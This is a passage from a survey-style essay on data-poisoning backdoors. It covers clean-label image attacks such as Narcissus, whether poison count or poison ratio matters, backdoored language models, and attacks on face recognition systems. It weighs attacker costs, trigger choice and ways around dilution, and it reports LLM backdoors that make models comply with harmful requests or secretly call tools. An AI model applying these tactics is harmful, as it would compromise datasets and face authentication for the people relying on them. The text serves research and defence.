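Zeng and colleagues noticed that all three methods start from an arbitrary trigger. A coloured square has nothing to do with birds, so a network needs many examples to learn to associate the two. They asked what would happen if the network treated the trigger itself as more evidence of a bird. The natural features of the class would then no longer compete with the trigger.

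Suppose first that the attacker had the victim's finished model. He could search for one small change which, added to each of his pictures of the target class, makes the model as sure as possible of the correct answer. He doesn't have that model, so he runs the search on a surrogate. In symbols, he looks for

δ* = arg min Σ L(f_s(x + δ), t), with the minimum taken over all δ in Δ and the sum over all x in D_t.

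Here t is the target class, D_t is the attacker's set of pictures of that class, f_s is the surrogate, and L is the loss, which is small when the surrogate gives t a high probability. The set Δ contains the allowed changes. In the main experiments, no colour value could change by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. The solution δ* is a faint pattern that covers the whole picture and serves as the trigger.

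This search depends less on the other classes than older searches did. If each class is a region on a map, an attacker who wants to push a picture of a dog just across the border into the bird region must know where the border runs, and that depends on the dogs as much as on the birds. An attacker who aims for the middle of the bird region mainly needs to know where the birds are. Zeng and colleagues describe their trigger as pointing towards the inside of the target class, and argue that this direction changes little when the surrogate's other classes differ from the victim's.

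The surrogate still has to learn what kinds of features distinguish images, so the researchers trained it on public images of other subjects. To attack a model trained on PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 public figures, they trained a surrogate on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and then briefly on pictures of the target person. CelebA replaced the photographs of the other 82 people. They likewise used Tiny-ImageNet to attack models trained on CIFAR-10, and Caltech-256 to attack models trained on Tiny-ImageNet. They report that no class appeared in both the public set and the victim's training set.

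The table gives the attack success rates that Zeng and colleagues measured, averaged over three runs. Narcissus is their own attack. The blended pattern comes from Chen and colleagues, and BadNets is the patch from the 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues tested these last two attacks with both false and correct labels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 25 of 50,000 images | PubFig, 3 of 12,454 images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 of 100,000 images |
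|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.44% | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Narcissus | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |
| Label-Consistent | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Hidden Trigger | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Sleeper Agent | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| BadNets, correct labels | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| BadNets, false labels | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blended pattern, correct labels | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Blended pattern, false labels | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |

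The three older clean-label attacks failed at these poison counts even though they had data from every class. The researchers also scored Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent on a single source class, as their design requires, while Narcissus had to work on all classes. Narcissus changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.39 percentage points.

The rows with false labels qualify the lesson from Chen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a crude patch with false labels did nearly as well as Narcissus with correct labels. On PubFig, with only three pictures, the patch failed completely despite the false labels, while Narcissus was almost perfect. With very few pictures, a trigger suited to the target class seems to help the attacker more than control of the labels.

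The most striking figure, for PubFig, comes from an attack with a single target person, the singer Miley Cyrus. Zeng and colleagues think faces were an easy case because they resemble one another, which allows a pattern that conflicts with none of them, and because the pictures were larger than in the other two sets. Both CelebA and PubFig show famous people, so the surrogate's training pictures were probably closer to the unseen ones than an attacker could expect if, say, the victim's users had uploaded selfies.

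The success rates also depend on the attacker being able to edit the picture he later submits. He makes the trigger three times as strong there as in the training data, assuming that nobody inspects test pictures as closely. He can do this if he sends an image file to a website, but not if he stands in front of a camera at a door. For the camera case, the researchers computed a small square trigger, put it on 50 training pictures of bullfrogs and showed it on a phone screen beside other objects. The model's output was "bullfrog", which did not happen when they tested a white square or random noise in the same way. The evidence is a video with no success rate, so it is weaker than the evidence from the trials with glasses.

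### What the attacker still has to know

Narcissus requires the attacker only to know the general task and to have representative pictures of the target class. Knowing the task, for example that the developer is training a face recognition classifier, lets him find suitable public images. Developers often publish this information when they ask for data.

The attacker doesn't need to know what type of network the victim uses. Zeng and colleagues combined three types of surrogate with three types of victim on CIFAR-10, and success ranged from 82.05% to 100%. Using the same type for both did not always give the highest success rate. The surrogate also didn't have to be trained on the target class beforehand. When the researchers trained it only on public images and used pictures of the target class, birds, only for the search, the attack still succeeded 85.88% of the time.

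It is less clear how many pictures of the target the attacker needs. The paper mentions "some representative examples", but it uses the same symbol for all the training data of the target class, which would be 5,000 pictures of birds in CIFAR-10 and roughly 150 of one person in PubFig. The researchers report varying the type of surrogate, the size of the permitted change and the length of the search, but not the number of examples. The number matters little to an attacker who uploads his own face, since he can take as many pictures of himself as he likes, but whether he gains anything by making himself the target depends on how the face system works.

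*Wicked Oddities* (2024) considers an attacker who supplies data for the target class only and knows nothing about the model or the other classes, as might happen with a face recognition system. It keeps existing triggers and looks for the pictures most worth poisoning. *Clean-label Backdoor Attacks by Selectively Poisoning with Limited Information from Target Class*, a workshop paper on the same idea, uses a public pretrained model to help choose the pictures. With this method, SIG, an older clean-label attack, reaches 91% success at a poisoning ratio of 10%. The ratio presumably refers to the target class, because the attacker has no other data. In CIFAR-10 that would be 500 pictures, twenty times as many as Narcissus used.

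*DFB* (2023) goes further and describes a clean-label attack that uses no training data, only knowledge of what the target class is. In one setting of *The Eminence in Shadow*, the attacker does not directly know even what the victim's model is for, and works with public surrogates and synthetic pictures. If these attacks work as described, keeping a dataset's contents secret gives very little protection.

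### Few samples, one class or another domain

There is also evidence on the other side. Li and colleagues studied how standard attacks perform in three cases where the attacker can draw pictures from only part of the data. The attacker may have few pictures, but of the same kind as everyone else's. He may have pictures from only some of the classes, or pictures from another domain, such as sharp photographs of cars when the developer's set contains small, blurry ones.

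They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three triggers: a patch like the one in *BadNets*, a blended picture, and an optimised trigger for which they allowed the attacker a surrogate model trained on the full data. All three succeeded less often as the restrictions grew. In a later test on aerial photographs, with false labels and about 50 poisoned pictures from all classes, the patch succeeded in 91.6% of cases and the blended picture in 79.8%. When the same number of pictures came from a single class, the rates were 69.2% and 32.9%.

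Li and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call entanglement, meaning that a network learns the trigger together with everything else in the picture that helps to predict the label. Suppose the attacker has only pictures of frogs, adds a trigger to them and labels them "fish". The model learns that a frog together with the trigger means fish. When the attacker later puts the trigger on a horse, the frog is missing, and the model may not predict "fish". If the poisoned pictures had shown frogs, horses and trucks, only the trigger would have been common to all of them.

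The clean-label case is worse for the attacker. He adds the trigger to pictures of fish and keeps the label "fish", but the model learns to rely on the fish itself from all the untouched pictures of fish in the dataset. With 1,000 poisoned pictures in each case, the attack was most efficient with pictures from all classes, less efficient with falsely labelled pictures from one class, and least efficient with correctly labelled pictures from one class.

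Two further observations are consistent with the entanglement explanation. First, the patch and the blended picture work about equally well when the attacker has all the data, but the blended picture loses more effectiveness when the attacker's access is restricted. The blended trigger is itself a natural image, so it should be harder for the model to separate from the picture underneath. Second, heat maps of the image regions the network relies on differ a good deal between pictures with the same trigger. None of this evidence isolates entanglement as the cause.

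Li and colleagues conclude that a simpler factor, the diversity of the poisoned samples, also matters. In their attacks on a CIFAR-10 model, an attacker who had no pictures from the developer's domain and used ImageNet pictures instead did consistently better than one who had genuine CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class. Secrecy therefore offers less protection, because an attacker can download a varied set of pictures without ever seeing the victim's data. However, he can label them falsely only if the collector lets him, and a contributor who may submit only correctly labelled pictures of his own face can supply neither varied pictures nor false labels.

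### A public model in place of the missing data

To recover the lost success, Li and colleagues used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. CLIP can compare any picture with any short description, so it can replace a surrogate trained on the victim's data. They used it to compute two kinds of trigger. One makes a picture look to CLIP like the target class. The other, which does not depend on the target, makes different pictures look alike to CLIP, so that the trigger outweighs whatever the picture shows. Before adding the trigger, they also weakened the natural features of the poisoned pictures.

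On CIFAR-100 with the common VGG-16 network, an attacker with 750 falsely labeled pictures, or 1.5% of the training set, could make even the standard triggers work more than four times out of five. The success rate was 0.878 for the patch and 0.825 for the blended picture. The two CLIP triggers, which use the public model, reached 0.984 and 0.988, removing most of the remaining failures.

The results on aerial photographs show that the attacker needs a public model suited to the data. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures, and with few samples its two triggers reached success rates of only 0.860 and 0.898 on the aerial set, below the simple patch's 0.916. Allowing a stronger change helped, as did replacing CLIP with a version that others had adapted to satellite images. With that version and the weakening step, the success rates rose to 0.990 and 0.989.

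When the attacker had only correctly labelled pictures of the target class, all the methods did poorly, including the new ones. The weakening step roughly doubled or tripled the success rates on CIFAR-100, but from a low starting point. Li and colleagues found much larger gains when they doubled the permitted change from 8/255 to 16/255, the limit Zeng and colleagues had used, but this made the alteration more visible. They list the weakness of clean-label attacks at low poison ratios as a limitation of their work.

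Narcissus succeeded with 25 correctly labelled pictures from one class, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because the two groups tested different things. Zeng and colleagues gave their surrogate extra training on the target class, allowed a larger change and tripled the trigger's strength at test time. Li and colleagues compared their triggers only with the patch and the blended picture, arguing that stronger attacks typically require the whole training set. Narcissus doesn't, so it would have been the natural attack to compare against.

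The two attackers also need different knowledge. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the names of the classes. The CLIP trigger aimed at a particular target uses every class name, in phrases such as "a photo of a frog". This is a mild assumption for objects, but a face recognition service does not usually publish a list of its users, and CLIP is unlikely to have learned to connect a private person's name with their face. The trigger that does not depend on the target avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues tested neither trigger on faces.

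### What the experiments leave open, and who has repeated them

In both papers, the researchers poisoned a small part of a finished benchmark, not a dataset that separate people had contributed. That is a reasonable way to test whether the attacker needs the other data, but it leaves out what a collector does between receiving a picture and training on it, such as cropping faces, removing near-duplicates or rejecting blurry uploads. It also leaves out the attacker's uncertainty. He cannot try the trigger on the victim's model before the developer has trained it, so if the trigger works on his surrogate but fails on that model, he may find out only when he attempts the attack.

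Both groups also used only one target class per dataset, so their results don't show how much the success rate depends on that choice. It may be easier to find a strong trigger for birds than for cats, or for a singer with many public photographs than for a user with four. Both groups attacked classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas many face recognition systems compare vectors.

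Later studies have mostly compared other attacks with Narcissus or used it as a test case. The most direct support for its central claim comes from *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a study of how to find and remove backdoors. Besides using the original CIFAR-10 trigger, the researchers made their own working triggers for CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs, each time with a surrogate trained on a different dataset. The idea that public data can replace the unseen data is therefore not limited to the three datasets that Zeng and colleagues chose.

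*Checkerboard* (2026), by contrast, compares several clean-label attacks under the same limit on how much the training pictures may change. Narcissus succeeded at most 25.48% of the time, even when the researchers made the trigger one and a half times as strong at test time. Zeng and colleagues, who originally reported 97.36%, tripled the trigger's strength, which may explain part of the gap. Their success rate on CIFAR-10 also fell to about 31% when they limited changes to the training pictures to 2 instead of 16 on a scale of 255.

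Researchers do not agree on the standard version of the attack. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) runs Narcissus with a limit of 8, half the original, and a poison rate of 20%. It calls the limit of 8 the official configuration. *SAGE* (2026), which tests a method for cleaning training data, poisons 10% of the target class, or 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with the 25 that Zeng and colleagues used. A success rate from any of these studies is weak evidence about the others, and people who propose a new attack have some incentive to accept a weak result for an old one.

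*FFCBA* (2025) reports that Narcissus worked poorly when used for several target classes at once, and that its results were unstable. An attacker who wants to impersonate one person needs only one target class, so the instability matters more to him. He gets one attempt and cannot average over three runs.

The face result, 99.89% with three photographs, still seems to rest on the original paper alone, but attackers may be starting to need less data about other people. The trigger in *Checkerboard* comes from a fixed formula rather than anyone's pictures, and it reached 95.72% in the comparison where Narcissus did so badly. If other groups can reproduce that figure, an attacker would not need a surrogate, only a way to get enough correctly labelled pictures of the target class into the training set.

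## Whether a few poisoned samples are lost among many clean ones

Once a collector has added everyone else's pictures, the attacker's samples may be spread too thinly to teach the model anything. There are two hypotheses about this. If success depends on the poison ratio, the attacker needs

m = r × n

poisoned samples in a training set of n items, where r is the lowest ratio that works. Every honest contribution then raises the number he needs. If success depends on the poison count, he needs the same m for any n, and honest contributions don't hinder him.

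Narcissus worked on Tiny-ImageNet with a poisoning ratio of 0.05%. If the ratio is what matters, an attacker would need 50 poisoned pictures in a dataset of 100,000 but 50,000 in one of 100 million, whereas on the count hypothesis 50 would be enough for either. With five uploads per account at the British price, the fake accounts for the larger dataset would cost $1,000 on the ratio hypothesis, compared with the $1 calculated earlier for 50 samples.

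Many experiments vary the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so they can't separate the hypotheses. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that take both pictures and text, reports that image triggers that did poorly at a poisoning ratio of 1% all succeeded consistently at about 5%. But the higher ratio also meant about five times as many poisoned samples. A useful test has to keep the number of poisoned samples fixed and change the amount of clean data.

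### The same poison in more text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

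The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, when they had seen similar numbers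 of poisoned documents.

The comparison across model sizes doesn't quite isolate the effect of dilution, because the models grew along with the data. Larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues note, and this could have offset a real dilution effect. An attacker would not have that advantage against a company that trains the same face network on more and more photographs. Better evidence for a model of fixed size comes from the two smaller models, where the amount of text varied fourfold at a fixed model size, and from the fine-tuning experiments.

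In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, with poisoned examples that taught it to answer in German after a trigger. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence for the largest set is weaker, because cost limited most settings to a single run. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

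The researchers also searched for a formula that would fit the GPT-3.5-turbo results. For the success rate S, with m poisoned samples among n examples, they obtained

S = (2/n)^(0.9^m).

As m grows, the exponent 0.9^m shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1. Solving for m shows that the required number of poisoned samples grows extremely slowly, roughly with log log n. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%, and going on to 100 million raises it by another 13%. The last step is far outside the data, and Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit equally well. The printed constants also give a requirement of about 32 for 1,000 examples, below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, so the formula is more reliable for the trend than for the exact number.

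### What can still change the count

The number of poisoned samples an attack needs can be nearly the same for different dataset sizes but still depend on other things, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With training sets of 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16, and the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A hundredfold increase in data changed the number less. An attacker usually can't find out the learning rate, so he would have to allow for the worst case.

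The number of poisoned samples an attack needs also depends on how they are spread through training. Models train on small groups of samples called batches and adjust their weights after each batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that involve poison. If so, a collector who shuffles the data helps the attacker a little by spreading the poison over more batches.

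The backdoors in these experiments were also simple. Producing gibberish or switching to German is easy to learn and measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more samples.

It is also uncertain how well such backdoors survive later training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In another test, training a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English substantially reduced the backdoor's effect. But that training countered the backdoor's exact behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor may not choose it.

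*SilentCall* (2026) supports the count hypothesis but reports a much higher number of poisoned examples needed. It studies backdoors that make an AI agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge, and describes 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

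Near that boundary, the random seed determined whether the backdoor took hold. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are weaker evidence about very large datasets than those of Souly and colleagues. They do show that the number of poisoned samples needed is not always 250.

### Clean data that helps the attacker

In *SilentCall*, clean examples also kept the backdoor hidden. In 31 of the 36 successful models with at least as many clean as poisoned examples, the backdoor activated on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, and one of its experiments uses pictures.

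The researchers took a small network already trained to recognize handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images. These showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with no patch in that corner. When the researchers put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the same 500 poisoned ones, the figure rose to 60.5%.

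Without the clean images, the patch and the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 always appear together, so the network can't learn which of them the label 7 goes with. Clean images of those digits have their correct labels, so the network learns to associate 7 with the patch. The kind of clean data matters, since the success rate fell to 6.2% when the researchers added 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead. All the runs had the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the rise.

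This resembles the entanglement that Li and colleagues described, in which a network learns the trigger together with the picture underneath. On new images of the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked with or without the extra clean images, so the experiment shows only that these images helped the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had not poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data can dilute poison. In one experiment, a language model learned to answer users called Michael in German, although its training examples were lists of numbers containing no German. When poison was very scarce, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on one example at a time, so their average was far below that level, yet their German backdoor still worked. The most likely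 reason for the difference is that their poisoned examples showed the desired behaviour openly, whereas the number lists carried only a faint trace of it, which clean data may dilute more easily.

The ratio is the more natural measure when the poison is meant to damage a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of a language model's training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage followed C × ε^a, so it shrinks as clean data dilute the poison. This poison has no trigger and conflicts with clean text on the same inputs, a conflict that a backdoor mostly avoids.

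### Older attacks on image classifiers

The main contrary evidence from image models comes from an older paper, *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). It repeated four published attacks close to their original settings and then changed one setting at a time. Two were the clean-label backdoors described earlier, Label-Consistent and Hidden Trigger. The other two, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, use no trigger and try to make the model misclassify one particular test picture. The table gives the success rates, each over 100 trials.

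| Setting | Label-Consistent | Hidden Trigger | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 86% | 69% | 92% | 88% |
| Common training method, with random crops and flips | 1% | 11% | 51% | 12% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common network | 80% | 18% | 4% | 88% |
| Changes to pictures limited to 8 on a scale of 255 | 10% | 59% | 7% | 80% |
| Victim pretrained on a separate dataset | 2% | 25% | 16% | 100% |
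| Victim's network type unknown to the attacker | 86% | 2% | 4% | 16% |

Every attack failed badly in at least one realistic setting, though the change that caused the failure varied. Label-Consistent's last figure is unchanged because the victim in its original test already used a different network from the attacker's. Success also depended on the trigger. Enlarging the Hidden Trigger patch from 3 by 3 to 8 by 8 pixels raised that attack's success rate from 20% to 69%. Giving Label-Consistent the Hidden Trigger patch lowered its success rate to 2%.

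They also tested whether the poison ratio predicts success. They kept it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned pictures from five to 500. If only the ratio mattered, success rates would have stayed the same. The Label-Consistent attack stayed below 10% up to 200 poisoned pictures, then climbed to 30% at 300, 68% at 400 and 92% at 500. Hidden Trigger rose from 26% to a peak of 62% and ended at 53%, while Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%.

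The Label-Consistent results suggest a threshold in the poison count but don't prove one, because the clean data grew too. The decline of Convex Polytope fits neither simple hypothesis. A plausible explanation is that its target is an ordinary picture, so more clean data bring more similar pictures with correct labels, which work against the attack. Clean data don't counteract a backdoor's trigger in this way if nobody else's pictures contain it.

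Adding more poisoned samples didn't make weak attacks effective either. In a standard test, Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of poisoned pictures to 250 out of 2,500 training pictures. Even when the attacker knew the victim's network, the Label-Consistent attack succeeded 1% of the time and the Hidden Trigger attack 10%.

The 2020 study gives good reason to be cautious about published success rates, but it tested only clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned samples' labels are meant to look correct. It didn't test attacks like the one in *BadNets*, which combines false labels with a conspicuous patch. Newer clean-label attacks such as Narcissus have done better than those in the study, although later disagreements over Narcissus's success rate suggest that clean-label results still depend heavily on the settings.

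### Why few clean pictures contradict a trigger

A simple calculation shows when clean data should dilute a backdoor. Suppose that the attacker adds m poisoned samples to n clean ones, and that a fraction q of the clean ones contain something the model can't distinguish from the trigger. Among all the training samples that seem to contain the trigger, the share with the attacker's label is at least

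m / (m + qn).

If q is zero, this share is 100% for any n. Every sample with the trigger then has the attacker's label, and adding a million pictures without the trigger doesn't change that. If q is one in 10,000, the share depends on the size of the dataset. Among 100,000 clean samples, about ten contain the trigger, so fifty poisoned samples make up 83% of the samples with the trigger. Among 100 million clean samples, 10,000 contain it, and the same fifty make up 0.5%. To keep his share, the attacker would have to add poison in proportion to the clean data. So the count hypothesis should hold if nobody else uses the trigger, and the ratio hypothesis should hold if the trigger is merely uncommon.

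*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) develops a related idea rigorously for attacks that change labels. It treats each picture as a point in space and the trigger as a shift in a fixed direction. A model can fit both the clean and the poisoned data if the shift moves pictures to a region where clean ones are rare, so the best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean pictures vary least.

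If the clean data follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger's strength must grow with the dataset size n, at the slow rate of √(ln n). If there is a direction in which clean pictures don't vary at all, any shift along it will work, however small. Real pictures come close to this, because they fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations. This may be why triggers too faint for a person to notice can succeed. A stronger trigger is still more likely to work. When Wang and colleagues raised the pixel value of a corner patch on CIFAR-10 pictures from 15 to 30, out of 255, the attack's success rate rose from 87% to 99%.

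Their theorems don't establish that a fixed count is enough, because they assume that the poison ratio stays above some level as the dataset grows. One part of their upper limit on the model's error with triggered inputs is the ordinary error on the whole training mixture divided by the poison ratio, m/n. If the ordinary error shrinks like n^(−γ), this part becomes

n^(1−γ) / m.

With m fixed, the upper limit grows with the dataset whenever γ is below 1. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the attack succeeds, though it may still work. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the poisoned share of the data shrinks toward zero, and suspect that the answer depends on the data and the learning method. For example, some methods label a picture by a vote among the k most similar training pictures. Poisoned pictures have to win that vote, so the attacker needs more of them if the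 developer raises k as the dataset grows.

The calculation with q also leaves out the competition between the trigger and the target class's natural features in clean-label attacks. This competition could make the Label-Consistent and Hidden Trigger attacks fail with 10% poison even if no clean picture contradicted the trigger.

### Many people, few pictures of each

A face dataset can grow by adding people or by adding pictures of the same people. Suppose a service has 1,000 users with 50 pictures each, and an attacker has poisoned ten of the 50 pictures under one user's name. If the service grows to a million such users, the poisoned share of the dataset falls by a factor of 1,000, but the ten pictures are still a fifth of that user's class because the new users add nothing to it. If that user instead uploads 500 more clean pictures, the poisoned share of the class drops below 2%, although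 the whole dataset grows by only 1%.

New users dilute a common trigger. If 2% of photographs show people in sunglasses, a million photographs contain 20,000 correctly labeled faces in sunglasses. These would weaken a backdoor that responds to sunglasses in general. They would have less effect on a backdoor that responds to an unusual pair, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments, other glasses did not set off the backdoor. The attacker can therefore avoid most of the dilution by choosing a rare design.

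An attacker who can poison only one person's pictures may be limited less by the size of the dataset than by the number of pictures the service accepts per person, perhaps four or 50. Both the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues and the 750 examples in *SilentCall* exceed that limit, though these numbers come from language models. Face classifiers may need far fewer, since Narcissus used three pictures, but Chen and colleagues needed several hundred for their discreet glasses.

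Scraping also limits how much a single source can supply. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the largest source for each class provided between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. They point out that 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes is 0.01% of the whole. But in a dataset of a million pictures, that is still 100 pictures, which could be more than enough if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pictures rather than their share.

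None of the face experiments described so far measured dilution directly, because none kept the amount of poison fixed while adding more people. The language-model results and the calculation with q both suggest that a collector shouldn't rely on the collection's size alone for protection. Limiting the number of pictures per person or per contributor directly caps how many poisoned pictures an attacker can add, however large the collection grows, provided the attacker can't get round the limit with more accounts.

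## From a submitted photo to a face match

Before a network trains on a poisoned photograph from a face collection, the system finds the face, cuts it out, straightens it and shrinks it. Each of these steps can damage the trigger. The picture that the attacker later shows to the camera goes through the same steps. What the network can learn from the photograph also depends on the type of system. Most of the face experiments described so far attacked classifiers that choose from a fixed list of people, whereas a door lock usually checks whether two pictures show the same person.

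### What the system does to the picture

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built 20 complete face recognition systems from existing parts and tested which triggers got through.

Websites and apps often shrink and recompress uploaded photos. Formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine variation that people hardly notice, which can weaken a faint digital trigger. A plainly visible trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses in the photo, easily survives compression.

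Next, a detector draws a box around the face and marks five points on it, such as the eyes. The system crops the photo to this box, which removes a trigger on a shirt or a wall but keeps one on the face. A trigger could also ruin the attack by making the detector miss the face, but this seldom happened. In one system, the detector scored 99.2% on clean faces and at least 94.2% on faces with a trigger.

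The system then aligns the face by rotating and scaling it until the eyes sit at fixed positions in a square. For the last network, it shrinks the square to 112 by 112 pixels. If the face was 400 pixels wide, each new pixel covers about 13 original pixels, so a single bright pixel would probably vanish. But alignment may help an attacker who uses glasses, because it puts the glasses in nearly the same place in every picture.

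Many systems also include a liveness check, or antispoofer, which tries to reject printed photographs and faces on screens. Le Roux and colleagues trained backdoors into this check with several triggers. One trigger, a pattern optimised against the network itself, got 100% of fake faces through when the check received the pictures directly, but only 7% when the pictures first went through detection and alignment. The researchers think alignment damaged the pattern. Glasses drawn onto the face also got 100% of fake faces through in the direct test, and 86.6% in the full system.

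The last network is the face embedding model, which turns the aligned face into 512 numbers. When a user enrols, the system stores the numbers for their reference picture. When somebody later claims to be that user, the system computes the numbers for the new picture and compares the two sets.

Training pictures for this model also arrive cropped and aligned. The developer usually crops them again at random and flips some from left to right. These changes almost disabled one of the older clean-label attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. Le Roux and colleagues also used random crops and flips, but their patch with false labels still worked nearly every time.

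### Choosing a name or comparing two faces

A fixed-list classifier can name only people who were in its training data, and adding a person usually means training again. An embedding model can match people it never saw in training. If f(x) stands for the numbers it computes from picture x, and e for the stored numbers of an enrolled user, the system accepts the picture when

f(x) · e / (‖f(x)‖ ‖e‖) ≥ δ.

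The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The operator chooses the threshold δ. A company can buy such a model and enrol its staff the same day without training anything.

During training, the model does have a list of people. The developer attaches a temporary classifier that has to name the person in each picture, and uses a loss that also pushes pictures of the same person close together. Afterwards he discards the classifier and keeps f. If many training pictures with a patch are labeled with one person's name, f learns to send any face with the patch to the same small region.

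The finished system no longer uses the names from training, and the person whose name the attacker used is normally not enrolled in it. The system therefore maps a stranger wearing the patch to a region where nobody has a stored reference, and the stranger matches no one. An insider has to enrol while wearing the patch to make the backdoor usable. After that, anyone who wears the patch matches the insider. The exception is a service that trains on photographs of the same users it later recognises, because the person whose name the attacker used may already be enrolled there.

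Until recently, it was unclear whether poisoned data alone could plant such a backdoor. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work concentrated on fixed lists of people. When they applied the usual attacks to systems that match unseen people, the systems made so many errors on clean pictures that people would be unlikely to use them, and the backdoors also worked badly. Their own attack changes both the data and the training procedure, but a contributor cannot change the training procedure.

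Le Roux and colleagues then showed that poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. They took five types of working embedding model and trained them further on data in which 5% of the pictures carried a trigger and were labeled with the same false name. Different people with the trigger then matched each other in close to 100% of cases. When the pictures with the trigger kept their correct labels, the results were uneven. The table shows how often one model inside a complete system accepted two different people, both with the trigger, as the same person.

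| Trigger | Model not poisoned | Poisoned, correct labels | Poisoned, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random patch | 2.9% | 4.1% | 97.8% |
| Wave pattern over the whole face | 89.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Large patterned mask | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.9% |

The first column comes from other runs of the same experiment, which used a slightly different patch and some pictures of fake faces, so small differences mean little. But the wave and the mask evidently make different people look alike even to an unpoisoned model, so their high scores after poisoning are weak evidence that the poisoning had any effect. Only the test with the small patch clearly shows whether poisoning had an effect, and that attack needed false labels.

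The attack also needed many poisoned pictures. When Le Roux and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned pictures, the patch with false labels succeeded at least 99.5% of the time with 0.05% of pictures poisoned, but at most 4.2% of the time with 0.01%. They trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so the lower share meant one poisoned picture in about ten batches, and they suggest that the model forgets the trigger in between. The share and the number of poisoned pictures fell together, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters.

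If the poisoned share of the training set matters, a single contributor is poorly placed to carry out the attack. The public training set VGGFace2 has about 2.9 million pictures of 8,077 people after researchers removed some overlapping identities. Poisoning 0.05% of that set would take about 1,450 pictures, but the average person has 363. Someone with that many pictures who poisoned all of them would supply about 0.0125% of the set, close to the share at which the attack failed even with false labels.

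### A face that matches everyone

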